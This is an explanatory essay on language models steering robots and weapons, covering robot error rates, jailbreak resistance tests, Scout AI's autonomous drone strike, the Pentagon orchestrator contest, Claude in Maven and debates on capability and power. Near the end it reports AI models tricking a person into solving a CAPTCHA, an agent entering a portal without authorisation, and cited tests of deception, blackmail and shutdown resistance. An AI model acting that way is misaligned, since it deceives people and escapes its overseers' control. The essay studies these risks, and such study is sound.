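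Published scores for the previous version, Gemini Robotics 2, varied widely even between similar tasks. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives success rates of 92 per cent for unscrewing a light bulb and 36 per cent for screwing one in. According to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*, DeepMind's head of robotics, Carolina Parada, said developers must choose between maximum accuracy in particular situations and the ability to do many kinds of task.

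Small changes in the surroundings can also affect performance. When Ahn and colleagues moved SayCan from the mock kitchen to the real one it imitated, the share of correct plans from the language model fell by only 3 percentage points, but the share of instructions the robot completed fell by 14, to 60 per cent. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* describes a robot that could walk on almost any floor except one thick, high-friction carpet. Fetch Robotics tested its warehouse robots in a simulation where people always walked to the nearest robot. Real people didn't, and the difference had "a huge impact" on performance.

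### When a robot makes a mistake

Artificial Analysis ran a separate experiment with a breakable dish. The models had been told that it was fragile, but seven of the nine, including Astra, broke it at least once. This kind of damage can't be undone the way a deleted file can often be restored from a backup.

Much of the recent progress, however, is on later attempts. Berman and colleagues found that on simple control tasks, newer Claude models did about as well as older ones on the first try, with Mythos Preview a partial exception. The newer models did better on later tries by changing their approach after seeing what had gone wrong. An average over several attempts, or a score taken after practice runs, can therefore overstate how well a model would do with only one chance.

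A model controlling a robot can also misread its surroundings or lack information about them. In one of Anthropic's trials with a real four-legged robot, Grok 4.1 Fast was looking for a table, detected its reflection in a glass door and sent the robot charging at the glass. In another trial, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a small bin in the camera image but judged that it was to the left and out of the way. The bin was directly in front, and the robot walked into it, caught a leg and dragged it for a couple of metres. A person stopped the robot both times. A more careful look might have helped, but some information never reaches the model. Krishnan and Ting's first drone system, from 2014, could not detect a crash and kept showing the lost drone on the map at its last reported position.

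The people in those trials were standing by and had time to react. A faster machine would have given them less time to react and the model less time to correct itself. Berman and colleagues built a pause into their simulator, but a real corridor has no such pause, and someone may step in front of the robot while the model is still computing.

Bystanders also haven't agreed to the task and may not know it is happening. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) cites audits in which person detectors of the kind used in social robots were more likely to miss children, women and people with darker skin. On the broader problem of safety around people, DeepMind reported that checking the robot's reasoning while it moves raised safe completion of tasks by 43 per cent when people were nearby.

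Small errors also add up over a long task. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, the steps are independent and a single failure ruins the job, the chance of finishing $n$ steps is

$$P_n = p^n$$

At the 96 per cent success rate that DeepMind measured, a robot would complete a job of 10 such steps about 66 per cent of the time and a job of 20 steps about 44 per cent of the time. To complete 20 steps 96 per cent of the time, it would need to succeed at each step 99.8 per cent of the time.

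Real steps are rarely independent, and a robot can sometimes recover. Suppose it notices nine failures out of ten and can then try the step once more. Its success rate per step becomes

$$0.96 + 0.04 \times 0.9 \times 0.96 \approx 0.995$$

and the chance of finishing all 20 steps rises from 44 to about 90 per cent. A bracket that has slipped out of the gripper allows this kind of recovery, because it is still lying there. If the first failure does permanent damage, the second attempt comes too late and the lower figure applies.

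Tests of whole jobs show this kind of drop. Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot làm trọn vẹn công việc* reports the first results of Robots' Last Exam, a set of simulated jobs in places such as cafés, shops and laboratories, published on 28 November 2026. On separate tasks, each with its starting position prepared, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 46 successes out of 80. At that rate, a chain of five independent steps would succeed about 6 per cent of the time. When nine models attempted 16 full jobs with a realistic simulated robot body, none finished any. With free-floating grippers and a movable camera in place of the body, Fable 5.2 finished five. Both the limits of the robot's body and the length of the jobs evidently contributed to the failures.

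### Orders a robot should refuse

SayCan scores each possible action for usefulness and feasibility, but not for harm. If someone orders a robot to take away a person's walking stick, picking up the stick is the obvious next step and easy to do. The only protection is that the language model may give a low score to an order it has learned to refuse.

Azeem and colleagues tested several highly rated language models for this kind of failure, using tasks a robot might face around people, such as helping at home or in a rescue, and every model failed. The models labelled "gypsy" and "mute" people as untrustworthy, but not "European" or "able-bodied" people. They also accepted dangerous, violent and unlawful instructions given in unrestricted natural language, including instructions to take away people's mobility aids and to engage in sexual predation.

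The study examined the instructions the models wrote but didn't establish whether a robot could have carried them out. In 2024 many robots would have been too clumsy. As models get better at moving robots, that clumsiness will offer less protection, and safety will depend heavily on whether the models have also got better at refusing.

Manipulated inputs have made models that control robots ignore their safety training. DeepMind's newer test, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, measures how well models resist disguised unsafe orders. Infobae reports that Gemini 4 Argon, the language model that supervises the robot's decisions, resisted 99.5 per cent of them, compared with 82 per cent for an earlier DeepMind model. UA.News gives 98.8 and 73.5 per cent for what appears to be the same comparison, on a set of 1,500 prompts. The newer model would still let through about 8 of 1,500 disguised orders by Infobae's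 figure, or 18 by UA.News's, and a person who wants to misuse a robot can keep rewording the request. The test does not measure whether newer models still judge people by who they are.

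## Language models in weapon systems

A language model's role in a weapon system can range from writing some of the code a year before anyone fires the weapon to producing the output that sets off the explosive. The publicly known cases fall into five roles, which differ greatly in how many people could still catch a mistake.

Language models could do several jobs in the earlier example of the truck that a drone filmed at dusk. Months before, one may have helped an engineer write the drone's tracking program. Another may have summarised patrol reports and intercepted calls about the truck for an analyst. When the commander says "send two drones and hit that truck", a model can translate the spoken order into a format that the drones' software accepts. A model can also plan the mission and task the drones, deciding which ones go, by what route and in what order. The last job is holding release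 authority, which means the weapon fires on the model's command and no person has to agree.

An engineer can test the tracking program before it flies, and an analyst who doubts a summary can open the original reports. Software can show a commander the model's interpretation of an order, or its plan, and wait for confirmation. If the model has the authority to release weapons, no person checks its decision before it takes effect. One model may do several of these jobs in a single mission.

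### From a chatbot to a rifle

In April 2023 Palantir, an American company that sells data software to armed forces, released a video of a chatbot for military planners. In the staged scenario, an operator receives an alert about enemy equipment in eastern Europe, asks the chatbot what kind of unit it might be and requests a drone for a closer look. The operator then asks for three ways to attack. The chatbot offers an aircraft, long-range artillery or a ground team with anti-tank missiles, and a commander picks one. The model summarised intelligence and drafted plans, and people made the decisions. But the commander chose from options the model had written, and someone would have had to think of any it left out, such as waiting.

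A video that spread in January 2025 showed a motorised rifle mount that a hobbyist known online as STS 3D had connected to OpenAI's voice model. The hobbyist addressed the model as ChatGPT and told it that they were under attack from the front left and front right. The mount swung round and fired in both directions, apparently with blanks. OpenAI said that its policies forbid using its services to develop weapons, and that it had told the hobbyist to stop.

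The model's main job in the video was to translate speech into movement and firing commands, although the order to respond "accordingly" left it some of the choices. A person had asked for the shots seconds earlier. The video is better evidence of how easy it had become to connect a model to a weapon than of machine judgement, since one enthusiast had connected a rifle much as developers were connecting email. OpenAI could also intervene, because the model ran on the company's servers.

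The Decoder's *Chinese researchers experiment with LLMs to control military drones* relays a South China Morning Post report on a system in which a language model makes tactical decisions for a drone. Researchers at the Chengdu Aircraft Design Institute, which developed the J-20 stealth fighter, and Northwestern Polytechnical University published the work in October 2024. A program trained by reinforcement learning (trial and reward) first analyses the drone's sensor data. Software turns the result into words, the language model chooses an action, and other software converts that choice into commands for the drone. In the example given, the drone operates a jammer that makes false targets appear on an enemy radar.

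The system reportedly made better air-combat decisions than skilled human operators or reinforcement learning alone, and it could reportedly adapt its attack strategy up to ten times a second, which would be far faster than the general models that steer robots in simulators. The project was still in testing, and the example concerns deceiving a radar, not firing a weapon. But no person could approve ten changes of tactics a second, so a human check would have to come before the engagement or at the moment of firing.

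### A blue truck in California

In February 2026 WIRED reported on a test in which AI agents planned and carried out an attack that ended in a real explosion. Scout AI, a Californian start-up that Colby Adcock and Collin Otis founded in 2024, ran the test at a closed site in central California. *An AI brain to control an army of robots* quotes the order as "destroy the blue truck 500 meters east of the airfield and send confirmation".

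In *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*, Jacobs retells WIRED's account of what followed. Someone entered the order into Scout AI's software, Fury Orchestrator. A model with more than 100 billion parameters planned the mission and divided it among smaller models, each with around 10 billion parameters, on an off-road vehicle and on the drones. Each smaller model acted as an agent, issuing its own commands to the software that controlled driving or flight. The vehicle drove to its waypoint and released the drones, which headed for the truck. The software, not a person, cleared one drone to detonate its charge on impact, and it destroyed the truck.

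Fury has the same slow planner and fast controller as the factory robots, but the system also includes an explosive. Scout AI (2026) says in its own announcement that Fury reads each vehicle's documentation and makes tool calls by writing structured instructions in the format the vehicle already accepts. According to New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones*, the vehicles keep the low-level code that stabilizes them, and a commander can say "find the red vehicle" and leave the method to Fury, which may send other drones to scout. Scout AI says that when one drone identified the blue truck, Fury redirected the other machines, arranged the next steps itself and then assessed the damage.

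According to Scout AI's announcement, Fury submitted its plan to the commander before carrying it out, then kept an operator "in the loop for supervision". Jacobs describes a strike without real-time human intervention. Both accounts can be true if the commander approved the plan at the start and nobody approved the strike itself. The drones hadn't yet found the truck when the commander agreed, so there was no picture of it to examine. The commander approved a description, and the software decided which object matched it. In the usual terminology, an operator who only supervises after that is "on the loop" rather than "in the loop".

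The test is harder to classify by the Pentagon's rule that a person must choose a specific target. The order was specific because the range had been cleared and held only one blue truck. If a second blue truck had been parked nearby, the machines would have had to choose between them, and the same order would have produced something much closer to an autonomous attack. The commander could not have known when giving approval which situation the drones would find.

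Scout AI has described the test in two ways. In February, Adcock said that Fury "keeps the human at the center". The company later called the same kind of demonstration "a fully autonomous, end-to-end strike mission executed by AI agents" in an announcement of new investment, carried in Intelligence Community News' *Scout AI raises $100M Series A funding*. Adcock's description fits the order and the plan, but "fully autonomous" better describes the last few minutes.

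The test shows that such a system can work, but says little about how often. A filmed success doesn't reveal how many attempts came before it. If a system succeeds with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A system that worked only 30 per cent of the time would have an 83 per cent chance of producing at least one good film in five tries. These numbers are hypothetical, and Scout AI may have succeeded the first time. But a buyer would need the results of every test, including tests in which the truck had moved or an ambulance stood in its place. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who supports military use of AI, told WIRED that it is difficult to verify that such models behave reliably and securely. Scout AI itself estimated that Fury needed at least another year of development before deployment. Otis's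 statement that the software is designed to follow defined rules of engagement describes its intended behaviour, not test results.

Scout AI also had to change how its models respond to orders. Adcock described retraining general models for missions until the result is "a warfighter". This has a practical purpose, because agents built on the best-known language models rejected about 98 per cent of military commands in a study reported by Defense One (2026). Retraining removes refusals that are an obstacle for an army that wants a reliable weapon, but that might occasionally have been right.

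Human approval can come later in the process. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* describes an exercise in October 2026 by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, as part of a programme on off-road autonomy. At Fort Knox, Kentucky, four ground robots moved, searched and detected targets by themselves, and the only shot was a simulated rocket. Jason Gregory, a technical adviser at DARPA, said "they don't pull the trigger until a human says pull the trigger". The operator could therefore refuse after seeing what the robots had found, whereas the commander in California seems to have had no say at that stage.

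### The Pentagon's orchestrator challenge

The full name of Scout AI's product, Fury Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, echoes that of a Pentagon competition that had opened five weeks earlier. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, launched the competition on 13 January 2026 with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, and offered up to $100 million in awards. Its announcement, *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), describes the goal as a software layer that turns a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into action by many machines at once.

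The organisers wanted software only, with no new drones. According to NextGen Defense, the main requirements are that the orchestrator can combine data across a fleet of air, ground and sea vehicles, stay within limits the operator sets, and keep working when it can't reach the cloud. Companies had until 25 January to apply, and the organisers drop any company that fails to complete a round.

According to *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by the Los Angeles Times, the work starts with software alone and moves on to real vehicles. Later stages add "target-related awareness and sharing" and finally "launch to termination". A defence official said in the launch announcement that the work would directly affect the "lethality" of these systems, though the Pentagon's sample order only moved uncrewed boats (USVs): "Move all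 USV pods 5 kilometers east".

Two unnamed people told Bloomberg that OpenAI's technology would only translate commanders' speech into digital instructions, and would not operate the drone swarm, connect to weapons or have authority over targets. OpenAI did not submit a bid, but two of its partners included its open-source model in theirs. A spokesperson called the company's involvement cursory. In one of these bids, the contractor Applied Intuition provides the interface and Noda AI provides the software that controls the drones. However, a diagram in that bid shows OpenAI's software in a box labelled "Orchestrator", between the operator and the machines.

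Some defence officials also wanted to limit generative AI to translation and keep it from controlling the drones' behaviour. That limit is easy to apply to the order about the boats, which already specifies the group, the distance and the direction. The competition has a more demanding aim. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who led the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group at the launch, wanted people to command in plain language "that expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities". An order such as "clear the ridge before dark and keep away from the village" doesn't specify how near is too near, or whether the deadline matters more than the distance. If the language model settles these questions, it has begun to plan. If it passes the ambiguity on, the planning software must resolve it or request clarification.

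Breaking Defense (2026) separates the problem of recognising speech over the noise of battle, where voice systems still lag behind text, from that of making the orchestrator capable enough to act on the command. If the model transcribes "fifteen" as "fifty", the planner may produce an excellent route to the wrong place, so the error can look like a success. Reading the order back would take a few seconds and catch many such errors. A system that translated 99% of orders correctly would still get about two wrong on a day with 200 orders.

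Other entrants proposed a larger role for AI. The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* reports that SpaceX and xAI were working together across the whole project. Google also got through the first selection but withdrew on 11 February. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) cites records that show the decision followed an internal ethics review. Google's official reason was a lack of resources, according to BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms*. Both may have played a part, but the records show only that the review came before the decision.

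Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use, applied and lost. NDTV's *Anthropic Made Pitch In Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud*, another Bloomberg story, gives an unnamed person's account of the proposal. Claude would have translated the commander's intent and coordinated the drones, a larger role than the one described for OpenAI, but it would not have chosen targets or made weapons decisions. Anthropic reportedly thought this complied with its ban on "fully autonomous weapons" because a person could watch the system and stop it. But the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon includes those that a supervisor can stop, so the ability to stop the system would not by itself have put it outside that definition. The proposal's stronger protection was that Claude would not select targets, which the "launch to termination" stage would have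 tested.

The competition was meant to last six months. On 19 November 2026, ten months after the launch, the department announced progress but no winners, and Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that the results will come out when the competition ends. ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* adds that evaluators ran live tests of the entries and considered whether the software reduced operators' workload, which it can do by asking them fewer questions. Neither account gives an error rate.

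### Claude inside Maven

The best-known language model in actual military operations is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds. It gathers intelligence from many sources and helps staff find and rank targets. In March 2026 the Pentagon made it a programme of record, which gives it a settled place in the budget. CSIS stresses that Maven was built for intelligence and targeting, not for planning missions or directing thousands of drones.

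Maven began in 2017 as a project to recognise objects in drone footage using computer vision. Claude came later, through a partnership that Anthropic and Palantir announced in November 2024 to help US intelligence and defence agencies work through large amounts of data. A vision program can mark a vehicle in an image, but it can't tell an officer which reports mention that vehicle.

The Washington Post, citing unnamed sources, reported in March 2026 that Maven, which includes Claude, had suggested hundreds of targets for the American campaign in Iran, provided their coordinates and ranked them by importance. It isn't publicly clear how much of this work Claude did and how much Maven's other software did, so it would be wrong to say that Claude chose the targets. The report doesn't describe Maven releasing a weapon, and people approved strikes, at least formally.

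A ranked list can still narrow the choice of targets before anyone approves one. If software proposes 300 targets and the staff have time to examine 50, the ranking determines which 250 they never look at. Scout AI's model had more control over a weapon than Claude is known to have in Maven, but its target was a truck in a California test, while Maven's lists concern real people.

### Writing the software for someone else's drones

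Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) disclosed that people had used Claude without the company's permission to help build weapons. The report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* lists six weapons cases: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The group in Yemen used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in place of software engineers and test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success.

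In one Russian case, developers used Claude Code to write and test software for a fully autonomous swarm of small attack drones, according to The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026). Claude's role was limited to this development work. A much smaller language model carried on the drone was meant to decide whether to attack, observe or return, without a person approving its choice.

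Tom's Hardware's *Russian freelancers use Claude to program autonomous combat drone swarm* reports that the developers were freelancers who had tried the software on development boards, which are bare computers for testing. It is unclear whether the software was ever used in flight, and nobody has verified the developers' claims of state funding. Anthropic banned their accounts, but the ban didn't delete any code they had already saved. The report relies on Anthropic's account, and Anthropic could see what its users typed but not what they did afterwards.

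The project was unfinished, but it matters because of who was doing it. Anthropic's researchers point out that improving any step of the kill chain has usually required highly trained people. If a coding model supplies part of that skill, banning one company's model from weapons doesn't keep language models out of weapon development. The finished drone might contain no sign that a model helped write its software.

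### Where the weapon is

Scout AI's drone exploded, but software elsewhere decided where to send it. In a CSIS paper, Bondar and Mande argue that such software is itself the weapon. They distinguish the autonomy on board a single drone from the orchestration that connects many drones to sensors and assigns them targets. The American definition depends on what a system does, but officials still tend to apply it to the drone. An army could therefore review every drone carefully without giving the software that directs them the same review.

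The argument is persuasive for Fury. If examiners tested only the drone in California, they would learn whether it flies well and explodes on command. But the most dangerous possible mistake, sending the drone to the wrong truck, could begin in another computer. A software update to the planner could also change overnight how the whole fleet selects targets, without any change to the drones.

CSIS's proposed definition covers software that can select and engage targets without an operator, but a few sentences later CSIS extends the rule to any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". Maven falls outside the definition as long as people approve the strikes, but the broader wording covers it and might also cover an agent that schedules fuel deliveries to an airbase. A rule that broad could give reviewers more systems than they can examine properly. Under the narrower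 definition, though, a developer could avoid the rule by adding one approval button, no matter how little the person pressing it knows.

*LLM-Powered Drones Could Reverse the "Democratization of Warfare"*, an essay from the newsletter Carnegie AI Safety, argues that such drones could return military power to the United States and China. Most AI-equipped drones today use narrow AI, mainly for vision and navigation. Ukrainian drones, for example, use modules costing a few hundred dollars to steer through the last moments of an attack. The essay predicts that language models will direct such modules and run whole missions. But a model on a drone can use only the information it receives, which the essay calls context. The United States and China have satellites, aircraft and large intelligence services to supply it, and Maven had 179 live data feeds in 2024. Smaller armed forces may be able to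 afford the model but not the feeds.

That seems right for targets that are hard to interpret. A camera can show that a truck is blue, but finding out whether it carries ammunition or flour takes information from elsewhere. The argument is less convincing for simple attacks. The order in California contained a colour, a distance and a landmark, and New Atlas reports that Fury relies mainly on ordinary cameras. An attacker who doesn't mind hitting the wrong truck needs very little context, so lack of data limits careful users more than careless ones. Jamming also narrows the superpowers' advantage, because a drone that has lost its link can use only the data stored on board at take-off and what its own sensors detect.

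### What is confirmed

The cases rest on very different kinds of evidence.

| Case | Language model's job | What people decided | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palantir chatbot, 2023 | Summarising, drafting plans | Which attack to make | Company video of a staged scenario |
| Chinese drone controller, 2024 | Choosing tactics, including jamming | Not publicly known | Researchers' own tests |
| Rifle turret, 2025 | Translating orders, with some planning | To open fire | Video and OpenAI's response |
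| Scout AI, 2026 | Planning, tasking and apparently release | The order and the plan | Company film and WIRED's report |
| OpenAI in the orchestrator challenge | Translating orders | Not publicly known | Unnamed sources and a bid document |
| Claude in Maven | Summarising, possibly proposing targets | Whether to strike | Press reports of combat use |
| Russian drone swarm | Writing software; a second model to choose attacks | Nothing at the moment of attack, by design | Anthropic's account, with no confirmed flight |

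No public evidence confirms that a language model alone has decided a strike in combat. The closest cases are Scout AI, whose technology came nearest but was used on a test range, and Maven, which came nearest to real deaths but had people between the model and the weapon. Reports of drones attacking by themselves after losing contact with their operators don't show this either, because vision software can do that without a language model. CSIS writes that no one has fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy, though the same paper later describes Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems. Even if the claim about Russia is true, it would not show that a language model was making the decisions.

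A first case might also be hard to recognise. Wreckage can show that a drone carried a powerful computer, but probably not whether a language model, a vision program or a distant pilot chose the target. Investigators would need records of the order, the model's output, the command that released the weapon and any approval in between. The armed force that carried out the strike would normally hold those records and might have classified them.

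## Does it matter how sophisticated the model is?

Scout AI's Fury and the much simpler Phalanx gun have both attacked something without a person approving the particular shot, and only the Phalanx is known to have hit the wrong thing. That makes it tempting to conclude that a system's sophistication has little to do with its danger. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. A system causes harm through what it does.
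2. What it can do depends on what people have connected it to.
3. People can connect a system of any sophistication to a weapon.
4. So a system's sophistication does not decide whether it is dangerous.

The three premises are hard to dispute, because the effect of a tool call depends on what somebody has connected to the model. A very simple system may be easier to connect, since the software that fires the weapon can treat any output as a command, even the result of a coin toss.

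The conclusion doesn't quite follow, though. A system's connections determine which actions it can take, but not which of them it does take. A drone with one missile and ten trucks in view could destroy any of the ten, whatever chooses the target. Whether it destroys the truck carrying ammunition or one carrying flour depends on how well the system chooses. The premises concern only how much harm is possible, but people who call something dangerous usually also mean that the harm is fairly likely.

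### Power, capability and agency

In his 2023 essay *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, the scientist and entrepreneur Gary Marcus wrote that in many ways "the critical variable is not intelligence but power", and that power often comes down to access. A single idiot with the nuclear codes could in principle destroy the world. In the near term, Marcus was more concerned about "mediocre AI" than about the machines far more intelligent than humans that worried many people at the time. He meant unreliable models that had very many users and access to a lot of other software. One company had just raised $350 million to connect language models to almost any program.

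Marcus's essay is a warning about access, but the warning depends on models being unreliable. He would worry much less about giving mediocre models wide access if they made very few mistakes. So the essay doesn't support the idea that a model's quality doesn't matter.

*AGI is not a milestone* (2025), by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan in AI as Normal Technology, defines the distinction more exactly as one between capability and power. Capability is a property of the AI system, its capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, while power is the ability to change the environment and depends on how people design the system's surroundings. A model could know more medicine than any doctor and still be unable to do a medical researcher's job, because nobody would let it run large experiments on patients.

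Kapoor and Narayanan find this reassuring. If people control the surroundings, they can withhold power from a system however capable it becomes. Marcus makes much the same distinction but is alarmed, because companies were already giving access to models that shouldn't have had it. They differ mostly about how careful people will be. In a later guide to Kapoor and Narayanan's views, AI as Normal Technology adds that risks arise when somebody deploys a system, not when they develop it. On that view, the important decision about Fury would be an army's choice to put it in charge of armed drones, rather than Scout AI's choice to train it.

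*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) separates intelligence from agency and divides agency into three parts. Preference rigidity is how consistently a system keeps the same preferences across tasks. Independent operation is how far it proceeds on its own assumptions instead of asking for clarification. Goal persistence is how hard it keeps pursuing a goal after its first attempts fail.

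In the earlier example, two trucks come out from under the trees. A more independent model picks one to follow instead of asking the commander. If smoke then covers the road, a more persistent model sends another drone to look instead of reporting that it has lost the target. A model with more of both traits need not be more intelligent, but it is more likely to attack the wrong truck without anyone learning that the target was in doubt.

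Boddy and Joseph propose controlling these traits directly, by changing the model's internal activations, which are the numbers it computes as it processes text:

$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha_d\, v_{d,\ell}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the set of activations at layer $\ell$, and $v_{d,\ell}$ is a direction in those activations that corresponds to trait $d$. The size of $\alpha_d$ determines how far the software pushes the model towards more or less of the trait. A regulator could then require a low setting for independence in sensitive uses, even for a very capable model. The proposal has no test results, and Boddy and Joseph acknowledge that it needs them. If they are right about agency, two equally intelligent models with the same connections can still differ in how dangerous they are.

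### A random number generator wired to a missile

Imagine a program that draws a whole number between 1 and 1,000 every minute and launches a missile at a town whenever it draws a 1. It doesn't perceive anything, plan anything or process any words. The chance that it launches within a day, which has 1,440 minutes, is

$$1-0.999^{1440} \approx 0.76$$

Few systems could be more dangerous to the people of that town. The example shows that grave harm does not require sophistication, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that sophistication is irrelevant. If the generator were replaced with a program that launched only after several sensors had detected an incoming attack, the system would still be frightening, but the town would probably be in much less immediate danger.

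How capable a model must be to cause harm depends on the harm, as the security researcher Nicholas Carlini points out in *machines of ruthless efficiency*. Large-scale phishing, in which criminals send fraudulent messages to obtain passwords or money, needs models only slightly better than those that existed when he wrote the essay in 2025, while other harms need more capable ones. The same is true of weapons. Finding a blue truck from a typed order takes much more intelligence than launching a missile at a fixed point, which takes almost none.

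The generator also differs from a language model in ways that make it easier to manage. Engineers know its odds exactly, it can't persuade anyone to give it control of a missile, and no responsible officer would want to do so.

The example does help with a long dispute about whether language models understand what they write. Some people hold that a model only continues patterns of words, and others that it couldn't continue them so well without some grasp of what the words refer to. A program that plainly understands nothing still destroys the town, and a model that sends a missile into the wrong truck kills the driver whichever side is right. Kapoor and Narayanan similarly set aside definitions of intelligence based on a system's inner workings, because inner workings are hard to observe and they are interested in effects.

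However, people often mean something more practical by "understand". In WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, says that an automated car can make very sophisticated judgments about the road but that "many times, it can't understand context". This is a claim about behaviour. If he is right, the car will do badly when a scene means something unusual, which can be checked on a test track. If two models behaved identically in every possible situation, it would make no difference to their victims that only one of them understood anything. But nobody can test every situation, so people ask whether a model understands in order to guess how it will behave in the untested ones.

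### The same streets with different drivers

A fair test of the strong version would keep the machine and its surroundings the same and change only what controls it. No weapon has a public record that allows such a test, but robotaxis come close. A car from Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, uses the same streets as a car with a human driver and can do about as much damage.

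By the end of June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Crashes that killed or seriously injured someone were 95 per cent less common.

Waymo made these calculations itself, and they involve some judgement. For example, it has to report even minor contact, while people leave many crashes unreported, so it raised the human figure for injury crashes to compensate. But others can check the public crash reports it uses, and the method also appears in a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). An independent study found a somewhat smaller difference. It counted 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people, over about 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's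 *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

The strong version can't explain these figures. Cars that could do about the same harm hurt far fewer people when a better driver was in control, and the same could be true of a weapon.

An average can hide large differences between situations, though. In Waymo's data, injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96 per cent, but rear-end crashes fell by only 48 per cent. The human figures also exclude freeways, where Waymo began offering driverless rides to the public in November 2025.

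On 5 November 2026 three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on a Californian freeway, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the driverless freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety". The department banned the cars from freeways on 11 November, and Waymo suspended its freeway rides across the country the same day.

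The cars repeated a kind of mistake that Waymo had already tried to fix. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the company recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June after similar errors in April and May. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions, so the episode doesn't show that its cars crash more often than people on freeways. But a system can be much safer than people on average and still fail where people rarely do. Andrew Hawkins, transportation editor of The Verge, told KJZZ in *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026) that most human drivers would have had no problem with the situations in which the cars made these mistakes.

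At freeway speeds, mistakes by the same driving software can do more damage, and a person has less time to prevent them. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that, when the freeway service began, one of Waymo's engineering directors described collisions there as "higher severity". Waymo's cars can ask a remote worker for guidance when they can't interpret a scene, but Hawkins pointed out that even a short delay is a problem at 70 miles an hour. A car at that speed covers about 63 metres in two seconds.

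### Access that nobody granted

Capable systems can sometimes obtain access for themselves, whereas the argument's second premise assumes that people grant it. Marcus's own essay describes a case, observed by OpenAI, in which a language model had no tool for solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs, so it wrote to a person and tricked them into solving it. The OpenAI agent in the Medicare case also entered a portal without authorisation.

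Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many of the limits on an AI system's power are, and should be, outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. In their guide they say that controlling AI in this way doesn't seem "particularly hard" and needs no scientific breakthrough. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to them, calls it "deeply wrong" to view AI as a mere tool that people can control without technical breakthroughs.

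The incidents of 2026 support the reply for software, since a leading developer's agents got past limits that were supposed to hold them. With a weapon, much depends on the kind of limit. If an engineer physically disconnects the firing circuit, a model can't reconnect it by producing text. A password offers less protection against a system that is good at finding passwords. If the limit is a duty officer with a key, a system that writes convincing reports might persuade the officer to turn it.

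So what a system can do depends on what people have connected it to and also on what it can reach from there. A more sophisticated system can usually reach further. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis may be wrong, and say this is more likely if AI systems become able to improve themselves.

### Why people hand over control

People can connect any system to a weapon, but which systems they actually connect depends a lot on how sophisticated the systems are. An officer who would never let a random number generator control a missile might well let a model do so if it had identified targets correctly for a year.

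Waymo's expansion followed this pattern. The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo will now drive on Bay Area freeways and in San José* (2025) reports that the freeway service used the same AI as the city service, after further development and testing. Waymo had already driven employees and their guests on freeways for more than a year. Earlier in 2025 it had also published research based on 56 million miles, in which its cars had 92 per cent fewer pedestrian crashes than human drivers. The expansion was not reckless, because good results in one setting are a sensible reason to try another.

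People also use a system more when they trust it more. Waymo warns readers of its data that total collisions rise with miles driven, even if the rate per mile is falling. Carlini writes that as people use AI in more areas of life, it could make millions of small mistakes that add up to a massive total. An army with a very accurate system might likewise approve strikes it would once have considered too uncertain, and kill more people by mistake in total.

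Kapoor and Narayanan expect businesses to avoid deploying AI without enough oversight because doing so is bad for business, and they want regulation to strengthen that incentive. Waymo's suspension is a fair example of such regulation working, since a public agency saw the incidents and had the authority to stop the service. The incentive seems weaker in war. An army may see a slower response as a greater risk than too little oversight, and the people killed in its mistaken strikes are rarely its customers or its country's voters.

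### Goals nobody set

Unlike a random number generator, whose errors follow no plan, a capable model may behave as though it is pursuing a goal its developers never intended, which researchers call misalignment. Boddy and Joseph cite tests in which language models practised deception and blackmail, protected their existing goals from change and resisted being shut down. They also cite an analysis that found the risk from misaligned systems grows with capability. So although they separate agency from intelligence, intelligence still matters, because a system that persists in an unintended goal is more dangerous if it is competent enough to achieve it.

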